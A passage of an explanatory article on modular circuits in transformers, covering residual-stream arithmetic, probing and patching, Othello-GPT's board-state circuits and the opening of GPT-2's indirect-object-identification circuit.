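# Modular circuits in transformers: whether circuits between intermediate activations can be reused, joined and substituted for one another

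## What a modular circuit is and how it differs from an end-to-end circuit

A modular circuit is a part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that starts or ends partway through the network's computation. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned by studying its internals. Most of the circuits that researchers have described in transformers run from the input text to the output prediction. In March 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called these end-to-end circuits and argued that the field would also need modular circuits, which have an intermediate state at one or both ends and which researchers could study separately and then join. Whether transformers contain parts that behave like this is an empirical question, and answering it requires testing several claims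 with different experiments.

### The transformer as a running sum

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. Leaving out position information and layer normalisation, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write what happens at one token position as

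h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what that layer's attention heads add, and f(l) is what its MLP adds. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position alone: it maps the vector to a larger set of simple units, the neurons, applies a non-linear function to each and maps the result back. Substitute each layer's equation into the next and the final vector turns out to be one long sum, with e for the embedding and L for the number of layers:

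h(L) = e + a(1) + f(1) + a(2) + f(2) + … + a(L) + f(L)

The model multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess at the next token.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. The paper also shows that each a(l) is a sum of one term per head. Textbooks usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by a single large matrix, but this is algebraically the same as running each head alone and adding its output. A component, meaning a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron, is a writer when it adds a signal to the stream. A later component whose input depends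 on that signal is a reader. The signal stays in the stream until another component cancels it, so a signal from layer 3 can still have readers in layer 20.

### Features, circuits and the usual experiments

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and describes the notion as fuzzy. Researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the length of the activation along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. Rai and colleagues recount that the word first meant connections between features, and that later work extended it to connections between components, whether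 or not researchers knew which features those connections carried.

Three kinds of experiment recur. A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to predict a feature from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, though the model may make no use of it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on some other input. Activation patching runs the model on one text, replaces a chosen activation with the same activation from a run on a second text, and measures what changes. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the effect of patching a component v as

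IE(v) = average over examples of | LLM(clean text, with v set to its value on the corrupted text) − LLM(clean text) |

where LLM(…) stands for the logit of the correct answer. The corrupted text is typically the clean one with its key words replaced at random. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the difference between the methods well: probing asks whether the model encodes a property, patching asks whether a component causes a behaviour, and only circuit analysis asks which algorithm connects the two.

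### Nanda's distinction

The best-known small example of an end-to-end circuit is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Mr D urs ley" and later "Mr D". One head, the previous-token head, records at the position of "urs" that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", a later head, the induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of "urs". The circuit for indirect object identification, which picks the right name in sentences with two people in them, is also end-to-end. Many researchers define a circuit as running all the way from input to output. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still defines it as a subgraph that connects the inputs to the unembedding and suffices for a behaviour. This is a reasonable way to work because tokens and logits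 have a plain meaning, while hardly anything between them does.

Nanda calls a circuit modular if it starts or ends at an intermediate activation. He compares studying circuits to recovering the source code of a compiled program. Someone who studies only end-to-end circuits treats the source as a single block and works out which lines to ignore for a given behaviour, while someone who studies modular circuits looks for variables and functions. Once a variable is known, the code that computes it and the code that uses it can be studied separately. His favoured example was Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, in which the intermediate variable is the state of the board.

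Nanda predicted that modular circuits would be shallower than end-to-end circuits, with fewer layers of composition, ideally so few that a researcher could analyse a single neuron or head on its own. He also predicted that they would be composable, so that a researcher could join two of them knowing only their input and output features, without knowing how the first computed its result. The first prediction is close to true by definition, since part of a path cannot be longer than the whole path. The second is more substantive and could easily be false. Nanda did not think language models were guaranteed to form interpretable intermediate features at all, although he thought the earlier evidence suggested that they do.

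Research on image models provides a precedent for modular circuits. InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, contains neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues studied these neurons using more than 800 hand-labelled images for one neuron, along with artificial curves whose radius and orientation they could vary. They found curve neurons in four successive layers, with the later ones building on the earlier ones. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the algorithm from the weights and then built a small network by hand that implements it. Their artificial neurons roughly match the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This circuit ends at a neuron rather than at the network's classification of the photograph. Curve neurons gave the researchers a ready-made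 place to end the circuit, which is seldom available in transformers.

### What a reader receives

The sum form of the residual stream has a consequence on which the idea of interchangeable parts depends. Take a later component that draws one number from the stream through a vector of weights w. If the writers before it have added outputs o₁, o₂ and so on, it receives

w·h = w·e + w·o₁ + w·o₂ + …

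Each writer contributes one term, but the receiving component gets only the total, which doesn't identify the writers. A total of 8 could be 4 from each of two heads or 8 from one.

Suppose the stream has three dimensions. Writer A adds a = (3, 1, 0) on some prompts, and writer B adds b = (1, 3, 2) on others. Two readers have weights w₁ = (1, 1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 0, 1). The first reader gets 3 + 1 = 4 from A and 1 + 3 = 4 from B. The second gets 3 from A and 1 + 2 = 3 from B. The signals are the same for these two readers, even though the vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.51, because the difference a − b = (2, −2, −2) has a dot product of zero with both w₁ and w₂.

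Layer normalisation makes this only approximately true. Before each read, the model rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so signals of different lengths change the scale for every reader by different amounts. If a and b were each the entire stream, dividing by length would leave the first reader with 1.26 in one case and 1.07 in the other. A single signal is usually a small part of a long vector, so the distortion should be small.

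An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector in the stream at each position. The match between the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one determines how much the head attends to the earlier position, and the values determine what information it brings back. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, which the LessWrong post *formalizing composition* lists as Q-, K- and V-composition. The induction circuit uses K-composition, because the record of the previous token enters the induction head's keys. Elhage and colleagues stress that Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, whereas two heads joined by V-composition act much like one head that moves information in two steps. To see how strongly two components interact, they multiply the earlier one's output matrix by the later one's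 input matrix. The product, which they call virtual weights, acts as a direct connection between the components however many layers lie between them.

### Finding the interface

To treat two circuits as separate modules, we have to specify exactly what passes between them. This activation, direction or subspace is the interface, and Nanda saw finding it as the new difficulty that modular circuits introduce. In an end-to-end circuit, the interfaces are tokens and logits, which are already known. In the middle of the residual stream, even the coordinates are arbitrary. If we apply the same rotation to everything written to the stream and to all the weights that read from it, every dot product stays the same, so the model behaves identically even though the coordinates have changed.

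The first of the two approaches Nanda named uses a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture itself singles out. The neurons inside an MLP have one because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, and attention patterns may serve a similar purpose. Where a neuron represents one feature, as the curve neurons seem to, that neuron is the interface. In language models, neurons often don't correspond to single features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features in a space than the space has dimensions. The pressure to do so is considerable because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage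 and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

The other way is to train a probe and take its direction as the interface. This does not require features to line up with neurons, but it is easy to get a direction that is only partly right. Nanda worried that a probe with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the direction the model uses might classify perfectly well. Such a probe may be good enough for reading off a feature, but it is poor for joining circuits, because pushing the activation one unit along it moves the activation 0.7 units along the right direction and about 0.71 units along others, which different readers may depend on. A probe can also pick up whatever tends to accompany the feature in its training data. For example, a probe for Python code could partly detect indented lines.

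Newer methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. Sparse dictionary learning trains a small, wide network to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a very large set. The directions often look interpretable, but the rebuilt activations lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4, and its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Later layers evidently use something the dictionary misses, and an interface based on the dictionary may miss it too. In circuit probing, which the review of developmental interpretability describes, the experimenter names an intermediate variable and searches for the smallest set of weights that suffices to compute it. The resulting circuit has an intermediate end point by construction, but the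 method doesn't establish whether the rest of the model uses the variable in that form.

### Reuse, composability and equivalent supply

People who call transformers modular may mean any of three claims. The first is reuse, the claim that the same component or circuit does the same work in more than one task or context. The second is composability, Nanda's second prediction. In testable form, this is the claim that someone who has understood two circuits separately can join them at an interface and predict the result. The third is equivalent supply, the claim that different circuits produce signals that can replace each other at an interface without changing what the readers do. If there are several such suppliers and several readers, the supply is many-to-many, as one would expect of a variable in a well-organised program.

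People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another. If a head does the same job in ten tasks but nobody knows which direction it writes in, this shows reuse but not composability. Two circuits may join perfectly at an interface that has only one supplier, which shows composability but not equivalent supply. Equivalent supply does imply some reuse, since the two suppliers share a reader, but each supplier may serve only one context.

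Even reuse is hard to establish, because a head that appears in two tasks' circuits may do different things in each, or may be one that nearly every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between tasks, and that removing one task's circuit damages other tasks as much as its own. When circuits were made of neurons instead, few neurons recurred even within a task, and removing a circuit mostly damaged its own task. Heavy overlap between component-level circuits is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share a specific function.

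He et al., inspired by Nanda, tried to measure modularity. They define reusability as the share of tasks whose circuits contain a given part, and sensibly keep it separate from consistency, the number of those tasks in which the part has the same verbal interpretation. Their composability score is less convincing as a test of Nanda's idea. It is the mutual information between the outputs of two parts when the first feeds into the second. If the second output depends on nothing else and takes discrete values, the score equals that output's entropy, which is high whenever the output varies a lot, whether or not it is correct. None of their criteria involves replacing one circuit's signal with another's.

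To show that two circuits supply equivalent signals, we have to replace one circuit's signal with the other's. We start with two prompts on which a feature has the same value but, by hypothesis, different circuits computed it, and record the signal at the interface on each. We then rerun the first prompt with the second prompt's signal in place of its own, and compare what every reader receives and does with the original run. We repeat the exchange in the other direction. As a control, we also substitute a signal that carries a different value of the feature. If the readers still behave the same way, they weren't using the signal, and the matched exchange would have succeeded whether or not the two signals were equivalent.

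The "every reader" condition needs some tolerance. With four times as many neurons as dimensions, an MLP layer's input weights generally span the whole space, so any difference between two signals slightly changes some neuron's input. The sensible standard is that a matched exchange should affect the readers far less than a mismatched one.

Checking only whether the model still gives the same answer can miss changes in what the readers receive. In the small example, suppose a third signal, b′ = (1, 3, 0), replaces a. It is closer to a than b was, with a cosine similarity of 0.60. The first reader still gets 4, but the second gets 1 instead of 3. Suppose also that the output is the first reader's number plus any amount by which the second reader's number exceeds 4. The output is then 4 with either signal. On a second prompt, where another component adds 2 to what the second reader receives,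 the output is 5 with a but 4 with b′.

| Signal | First reader | Second reader | Output, first prompt | Output, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| b = (1, 3, 2) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| b′ = (1, 3, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

(The reader columns give the values on the first prompt.)

On the first prompt, all three signals pass the output test because the second reader stays below its threshold in every case. The output test exposes b′ only on the second prompt, but checking the second reader directly would have exposed it on the first. A difference can also disappear from the output if two changed readers push the answer in opposite directions and cancel, or if a later component makes up for what an earlier one lost. The logit of a single answer token can also miss differences because it is one number computed from a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.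 Faithfulness, the usual score for a circuit, has the same weakness because it measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything else.

If every reader, including the unembedding, receives the same input as before, the output must stay the same, but an unchanged output does not show that every reader received the same input. It is stronger evidence of this when the prompts are more varied and the output depends on more of the readers.

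## Othello-GPT: many circuits compute one board state, and many read it

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda described many early circuits in Othello-GPT that together compute one representation of the board, and many late circuits that each use it. If he is right, the board state is an interface between the two groups of circuits, and its meaning can be checked against the rules of the game. Researchers have since traced circuits that compute the board state and circuits that use it.

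### A board in the residual stream

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in sequences of random legal moves. The model receives only the list of moves so far, in a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. Because its training moves were random, it learned to spread its prediction evenly over the legal moves instead of favouring good ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the model on 58,992 positions and found that it predicted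 a legal move in 99.94% of them.

Li and colleagues first looked for the board with probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got no more than 75% of squares right, while small non-linear networks got 98.7%, which suggested that the model stored the board in a non-linear code. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports above 99% accuracy with linear probes when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white.

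The labels matter because a linear probe has to use the same weights on every turn. Suppose one direction in the stream stands for "this disc belongs to the player whose turn it is". A black disc then pushes the stream one way along that direction on Black's turns and the opposite way on White's, so a linear probe for "black" fails even though the information is there. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining the direction with whose turn it is.

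| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square is mine, yours or empty (accuracy, %) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Latest move flipped this disc (F1 score, %) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

(The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms. Both rows come from linear probes.)

These accuracies need a baseline, because guessing the most common state of each square at each move number already gets 61.8% right. *How High Is 0.6?* uses a stronger baseline, which predicts the board from summaries of the move list that never simulate a flip. The fullest summary records whether anyone has moved on the square, who did and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would be if discs never changed colour, so any accuracy a probe achieves beyond this baseline must come from the flips. The paper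 concludes that the case for a world model is strongest with the relative labels.

To check that the model uses this information, Nanda and colleagues edited the board. To turn a disc from yours to mine, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the stream at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction and α sets the size of the push. They then listed the N legal moves on the edited board and compared them with the model's top N predictions, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Because the two lists are equally long, half of these errors are misses, so the edit reduced misses from about 1.4 per position to one in every 20 positions. When the edit erased a disc, average errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

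This is good evidence for composability, because the experimenter sets the board state in place of the circuits that normally write it and, knowing only the interface, predicts what the rest of the model will do. It is not evidence of equivalent supply, because the added vector comes from a probe and not from a second circuit inside the model. The experiment also checks only the model's output, not what each circuit that reads the board receives.

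### How the early layers fill in the board

Empty squares are the easiest part of the board state to compute, because a square stays filled once a player has moved there. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the embedding of the latest move marks the square just filled, and heads in layer 0 pass this information to later positions in the sequence.

Nanda and colleagues found this circuit in the weights. They multiplied each move's embedding by a first-layer head's value and output matrices, then compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, strongly negative because a played square isn't empty. Accordingly, a probe for empty squares improves from 76.8% just before the first attention layer to 98.9% just after it.

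Some heads in the first layer attend only to one player's moves and some only to the other's, so the head that marks A4 as filled depends on who moved there. The EMPTY circuit is therefore a simple candidate for equivalent supply, because different heads supply "A4 is not empty" in different games. But the similarity of −0.862 uses only the best-matching head for each square, so it is weak evidence of how alike the heads' outputs are. Nanda and colleagues also did not replace one head's output with another's.

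Colours are harder to compute. A programmer would update the board after each move, but a transformer can't feed its finished board back into its own early layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that a recurrent computation would need about 60 layers, one per move. Othello-GPT has only eight, so it must work out the board at every move in parallel, using partial results those layers have already written at earlier moves.

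Othello-GPT seems to compute the board state partly by copying. Jim Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposed that attention heads copy each disc's colour from previous moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. The heads' attention patterns hardly vary from game to game, which is consistent with a general-purpose copying mechanism. To test this, Maar reduced the residual stream to a few directions per square, such as "mine", "yours" and "flipped", and checked whether the attention layers would still write the same colours. They did for 81.8% of filled squares, and for up to 97% at some combinations of layer, move and square. He calls the circuit a rough approximation of what the attention layers do, which seems fair.

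After copying, the model still has to account for the discs that the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "flipped", separate from the directions for the board itself. Subtracting this direction for one flipped disc reduced the model's errors relative to the unflipped board from 1.686 to 0.486. Later computation therefore uses the "flipped" direction, although editing it works less well than editing the board directly.

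In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller Othello model, with 6 layers and 128 dimensions, and traced both copying and flipping in it. They trained a sparse dictionary on the output of every attention and MLP layer, then traced active features back to the earlier features that contributed to them. In one position, White has just moved on b4 and flipped the disc on c3, which lies between b4 and White's disc on d2. Three features from the first attention layer represent the last three moves, which lie in a line. Attention also supplies the colour of each move, and the MLP in layer 1 works like an AND gate, computing from the pattern white–black–white that the middle disc has flipped.

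Two attention heads in layer 2 then gather information about the neighbourhood, head 5 from White's moves and head 2 from Black's. They have to treat labels differently, because the discs that the model labelled "mine" at Black's move must count as the opponent's at White's. Both heads still contribute to a single feature that describes six squares. The three largest contributions account for only a small part of that feature's activation, and most of the others come from features with the same or nearly the same meaning. He and colleagues found this redundancy even though they trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training. They present these as case studies on particular inputs and don't claim that the model always works this way.

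### One rule on one position

The note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces a colour update in Li's original model neuron by neuron. In one game, a player plays A4 on the sixth move. Letters mark rows and numbers mark columns, so C4 is two cells below A4. After layer 0, the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs", meaning it belongs to the player who just moved.

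Most of that change comes from the MLP in layer 1. Along the direction "C4 is mine", the MLP contributes −0.77, attention in the same layer contributes +0.19, and everything written earlier contributes −0.07. Within the MLP, neuron L1N421 (neuron 421 of layer 1) accounts for about 37% of the change. Its output weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The neuron gets nearly all its input from the residual stream after layer 0. Of a total of 3.62, the embedding supplies 1.00, attention 1.50 and the MLP 1.12. The MLP's share comes mostly from one neuron, L0N260, which detects a move on A4. The embedding and MLP shares, about 60% of the input together, trace back to the move on A4. Multiplying 37% by 60% gives about 22%, so the note estimates that the rule "A4 was just played, so the column below is theirs" explains 20–25% of the change. Two more neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supply another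 30% of the MLP's direct contribution and also push several squares in that column towards "theirs".

As a rule of Othello this is wrong. A move on A4 might flip discs along a row or a diagonal instead, leaving the column alone. Among 50 test games, there were 13 in which B4 or C4 did not end up as theirs after the move on A4. In six of them one of the two squares was empty, and L1N421 stayed silent. In the other seven, at least one of the squares held a "mine" disc and the neuron fired anyway. So it fired in 44 games and was right about both squares in 37. The rule it follows is

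A4 just played AND B4 filled AND C4 filled → push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs"

D4 needs no check, since it is one of the four central squares that start with a disc.

The note also explains why L1N421 does not fire when B4 is empty. Three heads in layer 0 carry information about an earlier move on B4 to the position where someone plays A4, and there they suppress another neuron, L0N377. If nobody has played B4, L0N377 fires and inhibits L1N421. In one such game, L1N421 received an input of only 0.79 from the stream, compared with 3.62 in the first game. The corresponding check on C4 has not been traced.

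When the rule gives the wrong answer, later layers usually correct it. In one of the seven games, the probe classifies C4 as theirs after layer 1, as uncertain after layer 2 and correctly as mine after layer 3. The note conjectures that the model builds its board from very many rules like this one, each often but not always right. On this view, Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics, and the board comes out correct because other rules outweigh the errors of any one rule.

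Maar's work gives some reason to doubt that such rules explain the flips. He found another neuron, L1N1411, that seems to detect moves that flip discs along a diagonal ending at C2. He then defined a set of flipping rules, each specified by an end square, a direction and a number of discs, and matched neurons to them by comparing average activations over 10,000 games. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the others to their average activations. This reproduced the model's flips no better than setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where he kept many more neurons.

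Maar considers this mild evidence against the heuristics account, though he allows that his code may contain a bug. His result doesn't rule out a larger collection of less tidy rules. Even L1N421, the clearest rule anyone has traced in detail, supplies only 37% of one update, so we shouldn't expect a few clean neurons to be enough. Still, his result means that the individually persuasive examples of rule neurons don't yet explain how the model computes colours.

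### Neurons that read the board

Once the directions for the board are known, a researcher can look for readers by comparing each neuron's input weights with them. Nanda's example was L5N1393, in layer 5. Its input weights suggest the condition

C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine

The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc on C0 would trap the disc on D1 against the one on E2, which makes C0 a legal move. In the positions from 50 games where the neuron was most active, D1 was always theirs and E2 always mine. The neuron's output weights strongly raise the logit for C0.

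They also raise the logit for D1 a little, which makes no sense if the neuron fires only when D1 already holds a disc. Nanda then compared the neuron's activations on positions with and without the pattern. Nearly all the positions with high activations had the pattern, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations. The pattern is therefore nearly necessary for a high activation but not sufficient, so the neuron must also depend on something else. Nanda could do this analysis without knowing how the model worked out that D1 is "theirs", which is the practical advantage he wanted from modular circuits.

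The method can also mislead. Nanda first thought a group of layer-4 neurons computed whether squares are empty, because their output weights matched the probe's "empty" directions. This was doubtful because layer 0 has already computed most of that information. The same weights matched the unembedding vectors even better, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. A square can be a legal move only if it is empty, so a probe trained on a late layer partly learns to detect squares with high logits. *othello gpt 1* (2025) also reports overlap between the board probes and the unembedding vectors. Some components that appear to update the board representation may therefore be changing the output logits instead.

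In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) systematically tested neurons as readers of the board state. They built on Lin and colleagues (2024), who argued for the heuristics account and identified neurons in layers 4 to 6 that recognise patterns making a move legal. For each neuron, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree, at most four questions deep, to predict its activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%).

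They then replaced these neurons with their trees across whole groups of layers. The model's accuracy stayed high, but it fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6, when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values. The board edits supported composability by changing the board state, and this experiment adds to that evidence by replacing the state's readers with trees that depend only on the board, not on the circuits that computed it.

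A more targeted experiment gave weaker results. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons associated with one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern held with positions where only the other did.

| Effect of removing one pattern's neurons | That pattern holds | Only the other holds |
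|---|---|---|
| Fall in the move's logit, all 60 squares | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Fall in the move's logit, 48 outer squares | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its old value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its old value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The paper's headline result, a five- to tenfold stronger effect, comes from thresholds like those in the last rows. Measured in logits, the effect is only two to three times stronger. More importantly, in about two thirds of cases with the targeted pattern, the probability stayed above 10% of its old value even for the outer squares. Other parts of the model must therefore be able to recognise the same legal move, as the paper acknowledges. The trees also cover only some of the circuits that read the board state, since over half of the neurons in layer 5 fall below the 70% threshold.

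### Building and using the board at the same time

Nanda and colleagues had to edit the board state at several layers before the model's predictions changed reliably. The model therefore does not finish the board at one layer and begin to use it at the next, as in the simplest version of Nanda's picture. They suggest that later circuits may still read the old board from what earlier layers wrote, or that the model may repair the edit, much as some language models compensate for damaged components.

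*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the stream to scratch paper, on which several layers write the board while several layers already use it. The model therefore can't be cut into two blocks, but the board can still serve as an interface at many layers if its directions keep their meaning from layer to layer. Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer and found that the probes point in similar directions.

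Much of the effect that the pattern neurons in layers 5 and 6 have on the output may pass through the final attention layer. When Maar removed the direct contributions of layers 1 to 6 from the last MLP's input, but kept what the last attention layer brings in, the model's top prediction was illegal in 0.061% of positions, compared with 0.007% normally. A circuit diagram that connects the pattern neurons straight to the logits would leave out this indirect path.

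A more serious problem for the modular picture is that, from about move 30, the legal moves are often ready at an earlier layer than the full board. If the model reads legal moves off the board, the board should be ready first. For each position, Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe gets all 64 squares right with the first layer at which applying the unembedding matrix gives all the legal moves. The moves come first more often towards the end of the game.

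Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is a strict test, because with 99% accuracy per square and independent errors, the whole board would be right only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of the time. The paper therefore also reports results when only 90% of the squares must be correct, or only the squares that make each legal move playable. The moves still often came first.

The multiple-circuits hypothesis is that the model has at least two ways of finding legal moves. One reads the full board. Another is a shortcut for endgames, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The shortcut might combine "this square is empty" with something like "this square is surrounded by my discs". Another possibility is that simple circuits make an initial prediction in early layers and the board circuit refines it later. The probe's accuracy also drops near the end of the game, either because the model can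 find legal moves without a perfect board or because it can't easily compute one and so relies on something else.

Editing the board still works in these positions. On 1,000 positions after move 30, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The paper concludes that the model still uses the board circuit in endgames, but the experiment doesn't show what the shortcut does. If the shortcut ignored the edited colours and could determine the moves on its own, the model should have kept predicting the moves that were legal before the edit. The board circuit may override the shortcut, or the shortcut may read some of the same directions, in which case an edit at every layer would change its output too. Separating the board circuit from the shortcut would require ablating one and checking whether the other still finds the legal moves.

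If there are two such circuits, both supply the same kind of signal, that a move is legal, and the unembedding reads both. They might then be equivalent sources for the output, though not for the board state.

### Substitutes or a division of labour

Most of the rules that write the board clearly do different jobs, because they handle different parts of the board. L1N421 handles three squares below A4, while L1N1411 handles a diagonal that runs towards C2. Maar found that different heads copy colours for different regions. Each square also has its own directions in the residual stream, so a signal that C4 is "theirs" can't replace a signal that G6 is "theirs".

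Rules that overlap on one square can have the same effect or different effects. L1N421, L1N1845 and L1N865 all push C4 the same way after the same move. Their contributions add, so removing one makes the total smaller. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best detect a flip on G2 and found that two write "G2 is theirs", while the other two do something else with the information.

The other situation is closer to equivalent supply. A move may flip C4 along its column in one game and along its row in another, so different rules should write "C4 is theirs" in the two games. Only the C4 part of their outputs could be equivalent, because the column rule also changes the model's representation of B4 and D4, which a row rule should not change. Swapping the full outputs would make other squares wrong, so any equivalence has to hold for individual squares.

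There is indirect evidence that the circuits reading the board respond similarly whichever rule wrote a square. Singh and colleagues' trees predict many layer 5 neurons well from the board, although their inputs don't specify which rule wrote each square. The trees would do badly if those neurons responded very differently to a disc flipped along a row and one flipped along a column. But the inputs also include the latest move and the latest flips, which reveal some of the history, and a neuron can pass the 70% threshold with nearly 30% of its variance unexplained.

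Singh and colleagues tested whether the residual stream holds more than one linear copy of the board. They trained a linear probe after layer 5, which reached 99.4% accuracy, then removed its directions from the activations and trained a new probe. The new probe reached 33%, which they take as confirmation that the model has no second linear copy. If so, every rule must write to the same directions by the end of layer 5.

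The 33% is puzzling, though. It would be chance level if the three states were equally common, but guessing the most common state for each square and move gets 61.8% in Nanda and colleagues' data. Unless the test weighted the three states equally, the new probe did worse than a guess that ignores the activations. Poor training might explain part of the drop. A shared direction is necessary but not sufficient for the rules to be interchangeable, because the circuits that read the board state might also respond to whatever else each rule writes.

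None of these experiments exchanges the signals of two natural circuits, but Othello is well suited to such a test because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. An experimenter could take two games that reach the same position with the same player to move, one in which a row last flipped C4 and one in which a column did. If the rules supply equivalent signals, exchanging the two games' residual streams after layer 4, at the latest move, should leave the activations of the pattern neurons in layer 5 almost unchanged. As a control, an exchange with the stream from a game in which C4 has the other colour should change the activations of the neurons that read C4.

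## Indirect objects in GPT-2: a signal that several heads write and several read

Unlike Othello, ordinary text has no rules that specify what a model's representation should contain, so researchers have to find the interface by studying the model. One of the best-documented interfaces in a language model lies in the middle of an end-to-end circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

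The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues made their test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but its IOI circuit became a standard example, and researchers still use the task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

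### From the repeated name to the answer

Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero. The circuit starts at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend from there to the first "John". Two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) attend instead to "went", the word after the first "John", where previous-token heads have recorded that the preceding word is "John". The duplicate-token and induction heads both output a signal that "John" has appeared before, and where, whereas an induction head would normally raise the logit of "went".

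At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) then give about half their attention to the second "John" and copy this information from it. The S stands for the subject, John, who gives the drink.

Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) produce the answer. They attend from "to" back to the names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads' output enters the name movers' queries and turns their attention away from "John", so that "Mary" receives 0.59 of it on average. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend to the names in the same way but lower the names' logits.

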